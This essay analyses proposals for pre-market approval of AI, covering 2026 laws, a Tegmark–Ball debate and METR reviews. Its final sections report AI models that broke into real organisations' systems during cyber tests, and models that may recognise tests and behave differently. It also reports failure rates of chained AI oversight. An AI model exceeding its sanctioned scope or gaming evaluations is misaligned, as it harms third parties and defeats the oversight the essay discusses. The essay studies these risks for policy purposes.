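FLI defends its numerical risk limit for Tier 2 systems by saying that other dangerous industries already accept such limits. Aviation is a better precedent than the two FLI cites. FAA rules require any failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing had rated a failure of the MAX software as less than catastrophic, so it did not hold the software to that standard.

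### AI law in December 2026

The third premise, that AI companies face no such requirement, depends on what counts as a requirement. A company can be required to tell people what it has done about safety, or to test for danger, but neither duty lets the state stop a release.

| Measure | Status | Disclosure | Testing | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plan, a report with each new model, serious incidents | Whatever the company's plan promises | None |
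| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | Companies must test the most powerful models | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model but does not approve it first |
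| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Filing with the internet regulator | Security assessment before launch | Yes, for services open to the public |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban.

California's law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so it doesn't cover most of the Claude models of 2026. The EU presumes that a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, a threshold that should cover many more of them.

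China comes closest to pre-market approval, since a chatbot cannot lawfully open to the public until its provider has completed the filing. But the tests mostly cover content, including politics, so a system that is good at hacking could still pass. The technical standard behind the tests calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of topics the model must refuse.

Laws for particular uses can be stricter than laws for AI in general. In the United States, software that looks for tumours in scans is a medical device, and its maker generally needs clearance from the FDA to sell it. Often the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A general chatbot that answers the same patient's questions usually needs no clearance, because its maker doesn't sell it as a medical device. Some rules also now apply to Tegmark's example of an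 "AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds". Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors, but it doesn't require them to test the chatbots before release.

AI companies are also subject to liability law. Parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of their children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims against Character.AI go ahead, treating its app as a product for that purpose. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products expressly cover software. A lawsuit can make a company more careful, but the person harmed bears most of the burden of proof.

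### Washington's attempts

By early December 2026, the federal government had tried several approaches, but none had produced a law requiring AI companies to show that a model is safe. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems. Companies would have to take part in the testing before releasing a system, but they could release it even if it did badly. The bill has not become law.

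The White House then considered vetting models itself. President Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May 2026, worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. Newsday (2026) reported that on 2 June he signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the companies agree.

Ten days later the government took much more forceful action. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which it had released that week, and to the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the order did not specify the security concern. Anthropic, one of the companies Tegmark wants to regulate, also said that the government should be able "to block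 unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Tegmark wants the government to have this power too.

The order's legal basis was export control. The department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal footing weak. In its letter, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, yet applied it to all foreigners. The department also treated letting someone use a model as exporting it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never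 sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the same regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. Anthropic has since returned to the market, and it released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. The US government can thus get a model withdrawn within hours, but in this case it acted after release, under a law about foreigners, and without publishing a safety standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet.

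The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace improvisation with a procedure. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte proposed it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. Its standard resembles the one for drugs, because a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve an AI system helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading control. This definition would exclude the suicides that Tegmark described in Ottawa.

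The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess their safeguards at least every six months, including safeguards for models that only their own staff use. But a company could release a new model between assessments if it published a report on or before the day of release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The Secretary would need grounds for believing that the danger was imminent, so the burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas drug law puts it on the company.

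The bill has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law, and even the emergency power applies only to models above it. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold as technology changes, but not lower it.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence followed that month, and FLI's AI Threat Prevention Act followed in December. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

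On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. An auditor might well find something alarming, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

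### Which version of the sandwich line is true

Tegmark's line about sandwiches is true of general-purpose AI in the United States and Canada if it refers to the power to stop sales of a dangerous product. A health inspector has a clear legal power to stop a dirty café from selling food. No American official has an equally clear power to withdraw a chatbot because it is dangerous, and Canada's main AI bill died in Parliament in January 2025. The line is false if it means that sandwiches must pass a safety review and AI doesn't, because sandwiches don't face one. It is also false for AI sold as a medical device, and for general-purpose models in the EU, where the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to order a recall.

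It would be more accurate to say that AI is less regulated than medicines. The United States, Canada and the EU do not require a company to persuade a regulator that a general-purpose model is safe before selling it. China does require a filing first, though mainly to control the content the model produces.

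## Whether the approach would work for AI

In November 2025 Tegmark debated licensing and bans with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write America's AI Action Plan. Their debate, which The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, covers most of the serious objections to Tegmark's plan. In 2024 Ball fought SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, because he doubted that the next models would help anyone make a bioweapon. He changed his mind about the danger after OpenAI released o1, which reasoned step by step and was much better at biology and hacking, and he supported the narrower SB 53 a year later. He told Tegmark that he could also accept tests for loss of control if someone wrote them down with agreed pass marks, though he thought the laboratories would run such tests without a law.

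### Nobody can prove that a model is safe

Ball's first objection was that a company cannot prove a negative. He said the Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for specific claims about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that its plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything.

David Krueger starts from the same difficulty when he argues that tests cannot establish safety. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that developers grow AI systems instead of building them, and that no amount of investment will solve the testing problem in the foreseeable future. Ball concludes that the state shouldn't demand proof of safety yet, while Krueger concludes that the world should stop building the systems.

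Tegmark answers that regulators want a limit on the risk, not certainty. For an aircraft, the limit might be expressed as the average number of flying hours between failures. The company decides how to meet the limit, and it has to wait until it can.

It is hard to see how an AI company would estimate its system's risk of disaster. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in every N uses. The chance that n tests all go well is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3N. To be 95% confident that disasters are rarer than one in a million uses, a company would need about three million tests without a disaster. Aircraft makers avoid needing so many tests by combining the measured failure rates of parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that detects a test might behave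 differently.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a company can offer at present. It makes eight main claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), each with supporting arguments. Its headings rate the dangers in words, for instance calling severe hidden misalignment across all situations "very unlikely". The company lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

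METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic damage and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

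A regulator could reasonably have approved those models on this evidence while warning Anthropic not to expect approval next time, because an argument that relies on a model's weakness stops holding as models improve.

In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was low, though METR accepted the claim based on later evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

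These reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The October reviewers worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared far more data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to keep it from competitors. An approval law could reduce this dependence, since a drug company has no such veto over the FDA, which reads the company's trade secrets and keeps them confidential.

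Requiring approval for AI would not supply the science needed to judge whether it is safe. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes what makes approval work for medicines. The regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, can check that the tests took place, and can stop unapproved sales. It also knows roughly what to look for. For example, researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Ezell think the lack of comparable indicators for AI catastrophe is perhaps the biggest obstacle to using this approach for AI, though they do not call it permanent.

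Requiring evidence can also help create it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Anthony Aguirre similarly told the Canadian committee that nobody builds a testing industry until a law creates customers for it.

Krueger would reply that some questions stay unanswered however much people spend on them. If he is right, the wait for a safety case could be indefinite. His objection defeats any rule that requires proof, including the formal proof FLI wants for its highest permitted tier, but not a weaker rule that a company must persuade a sceptical reviewer who can see everything.

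### One regulator for a general-purpose technology

Ball would leave general-purpose models mostly alone and regulate what people do with them. He compared them to the computers a restaurant uses to order ham, which nobody regulates as ham equipment. For bioweapons, he pointed to laboratories that handle dangerous germs and to companies that make DNA to order, which can check each requested sequence against known pathogens. He had worked on DNA screening policy in the White House. He expected wider standards to take a decade or more to develop, as people used the technology, some of them got hurt, courts awarded damages, and engineers and governments gradually wrote down what they had learned. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might arrive after superintelligence, Ball said "maybe, yes".

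Tegmark agreed that regulating after harm had worked for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after people had died. He thinks this method stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, as with hydrogen bombs, which nobody proposes to sell first and regulate later. He would keep the method for tools below that threshold and require approval only for those above it.

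Ball conceded that if a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small fraction of their losses. He accepted that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond the courts.

His physical bottlenecks are a real alternative for some of those risks. Screening DNA orders works whichever model designed the sequence, including one downloaded from abroad. But a cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory or DNA, and neither does a model's escape from its developer's computers.

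Although the AI Now Institute generally wants much tougher rules for technology companies, it gives Ball some support. It concludes that FDA-style checks work best for particular applications, where a regulator can ask whether a product does a stated job safely. For the general models behind those applications, it warns that listing every possible harm in advance may not be feasible, and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole banking system. Carpenter and Ezell add that customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so the system in use may no longer be the one the regulator approved.

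Yet both comparisons with the FDA favour acting before release. The AI Now Institute calls pre-market approval potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because the company wants approval that only the regulator can give. The regulator has less leverage afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further.

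Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first, as the United States did with drugs between 1906 and 1938. They concede that this could fail if the most severe risks materialise early. The breadth of AI is a good reason not to license every chatbot for every use. But Ball's account of how standards normally develop does not explain how they would arrive in time for the few systems that might cause irrecoverable harm.

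### Delay, capture and free speech

The best evidence on whether requiring approval holds back new products comes from medicines. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the law in 1962. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law changed and that other countries had seen a similar decline.

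A later change gives clearer evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The same year, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later over safety.

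Ball had a different complaint about the FDA. He said the agency built its system around large trials that measure average effects, which suit personalised treatments badly because each patient's cancer is different. He added that the companies that run those trials now have an interest in keeping them. When Tegmark asked whether he wanted to close the agency, Ball said it needed "deep and profound reform", but agreed that someone should test drugs before people take them.

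Tegmark won that exchange, though it settles less than he suggested. Philipson's figures support reviewing drugs faster, not abolishing review. But they measure delays of months, while Tegmark was willing to wait 20 years for superintelligence. If the same rule also kept today's general-purpose agents off the market, the lost benefits could be far larger than anything in the drug studies.

Ball's worry about threatened industries depends on what the regulator is told to assess. He wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expected all nine justices to vote in the model's favour. He was more worried about letting union representatives and other interested parties vote on whether a model might eliminate jobs or be dangerous in some vaguer sense, because they might block a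 system that would do great good. Tegmark agreed that the process could become very political. He said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government.

Narrow instructions would help with vetoes but not with capture by the largest companies. The AI Now Institute admires much of what the FDA does, but says the agency's hurdles hinder competition, its staff move to and from industry, and its reliance on company fees gives those companies leverage. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Microsoft lobbied for licensing too. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval is easier to run when an industry has only a few firms. If so, an AI regulator could most easily supervise the kind of concentrated market that critics fear it would entrench. Ball worried less about losing to China than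 about a society in which a small group controls the technology and most people have little power, which he thought licensing would make more likely.

Requiring approval for AI could also conflict with free speech protections in American law. Courts distrust any rule that makes people get official permission before they speak, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is still unsettled. The judge in the Character.AI case said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage. The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring approval to sell a product may be legally safer than requiring approval to market it. That would suit a chatbot sold by subscription much better than a model published for anyone to download.

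### Whether China would gain

Ball thought the United States would do itself serious harm by slowing down while others did not, and he doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide ban. Tegmark replied that people confuse two races. One is for economic and military power, and a country wins it by building useful tools that it can control. The other is to release superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. He calls that a "suicide race" because even the winner loses control. On this view, the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to stay out of the second race, since it would be unlikely to let a company build something that could overthrow it.

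His evidence for the party's attitude was Elon Musk's story of telling Chinese officials in the spring of 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Tegmark said that the officials looked dismayed and that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. The dates don't fit this account, because China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media from January 2023. It published draft rules for generative AI that April, before Musk's visit at the end of May, and the final version in July.

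The party may well still fear losing control, and Tegmark's distinction between the two races is sound for their end points. It is less useful for the systems built along the way. A general-purpose agent that writes software and runs experiments is an excellent tool for the first race and also a step towards the second, so a strict rule on such agents would slow an American company in both.

American companies need not lose their home market under a strict AI law. A foreign drug maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling in the United States, and an AI law could treat a Chinese chatbot the same way. American companies would still be at a disadvantage abroad, and customers at home might download foreign models instead. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. They also note that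 strict regulation is not always a disadvantage, since Europe once had weaker drug standards than the United States and moved towards the American ones.

Krueger's proposal to stop making advanced AI chips would also bind China, but it would require an international agreement that neither the US nor China has offered. Both countries have reason to ban uncontrollable superintelligence, so the China objection is weak against such a ban. It is much stronger against one country's rules for the AI agents people already use.

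### The danger before release

In 2026 several AI systems harmed outsiders during testing, not through products sold to them. The best-known case was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

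The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

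A rule about sales would not have prevented any of this, and requiring more testing could have led to more of it. In its August report, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. The report also covered a model that Anthropic was using only internally and that was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5.

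FLI's proposals address part of the problem. In its 2025 tiers, registration, approval of a safety plan and the cap on computing power apply from the training stage. A decent plan would require hacking tests to run on isolated computers, which might have prevented the accidents at Anthropic's partner. But the duty to formally prove control applies only at deployment. The pre-use testing in FLI's December 2026 bill fits these cases better.

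The FDA's power to stop a human trial before it starts is a closer precedent for AI than its final approval of a drug, because the trial itself can hurt people. Tegmark makes the same point with his comparison to virus research, which he used in the debate to argue for binding rules on AI that improves AI. The incidents support his case for state supervision but count against putting the main checkpoint at the point of sale. They also show that official testers need supervision.

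### The two estimates of catastrophe

Ball put his probability of doom below 1%, perhaps at 0.01%. Tegmark said the chance of humans losing control was "definitely over 90%" without something like an FDA for AI. The host, Liron Shapira, misquoted Ball's figure as 0.1% and called the difference between the two men's estimates the crux of the debate.

Ball and Tegmark were estimating different events. Ball was thinking of AI systems that take over the world and kill large numbers of people. Tegmark was estimating the chance of losing control, which need not kill anyone, if companies could legally launch superintelligence. Tegmark described himself as optimistic overall because he expected governments to step in. Ball later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

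Tegmark said that he and three graduate students had studied the most popular plan for controlling superintelligence, and that it failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The paper is *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark. The plan is a chain in which a trusted AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The researchers measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, then calculated how often a chain would succeed.

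"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" expresses the gap in ability in Elo points, the scale that chess players use. A 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven. Across that gap, the best chain of AI overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% at catching flaws hidden in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The failure rates therefore run from about 48% to 91%, and Tegmark's figure of 92% is close to the worst of them.

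Success fell further as the gap grew, so failure rates could exceed 92% with a much stronger system. The study gives good reason to doubt one method of control, but it can't provide a probability of catastrophe, because a failure in one of these games is not equivalent to the loss of the planet.

Some arithmetic suggests that Ball and Tegmark could favour different policies even if they agreed on the risk, contrary to what Shapira thought. Taken at face value as a risk of extinction, Ball's 0.01% implies 34,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million, so preventing those deaths would be worth about $440 billion. Even at Ball's estimate, an expensive regulator could be justified if it removed the danger. But Ball told Tegmark that a licensing regime could well turn out "worse for safety".
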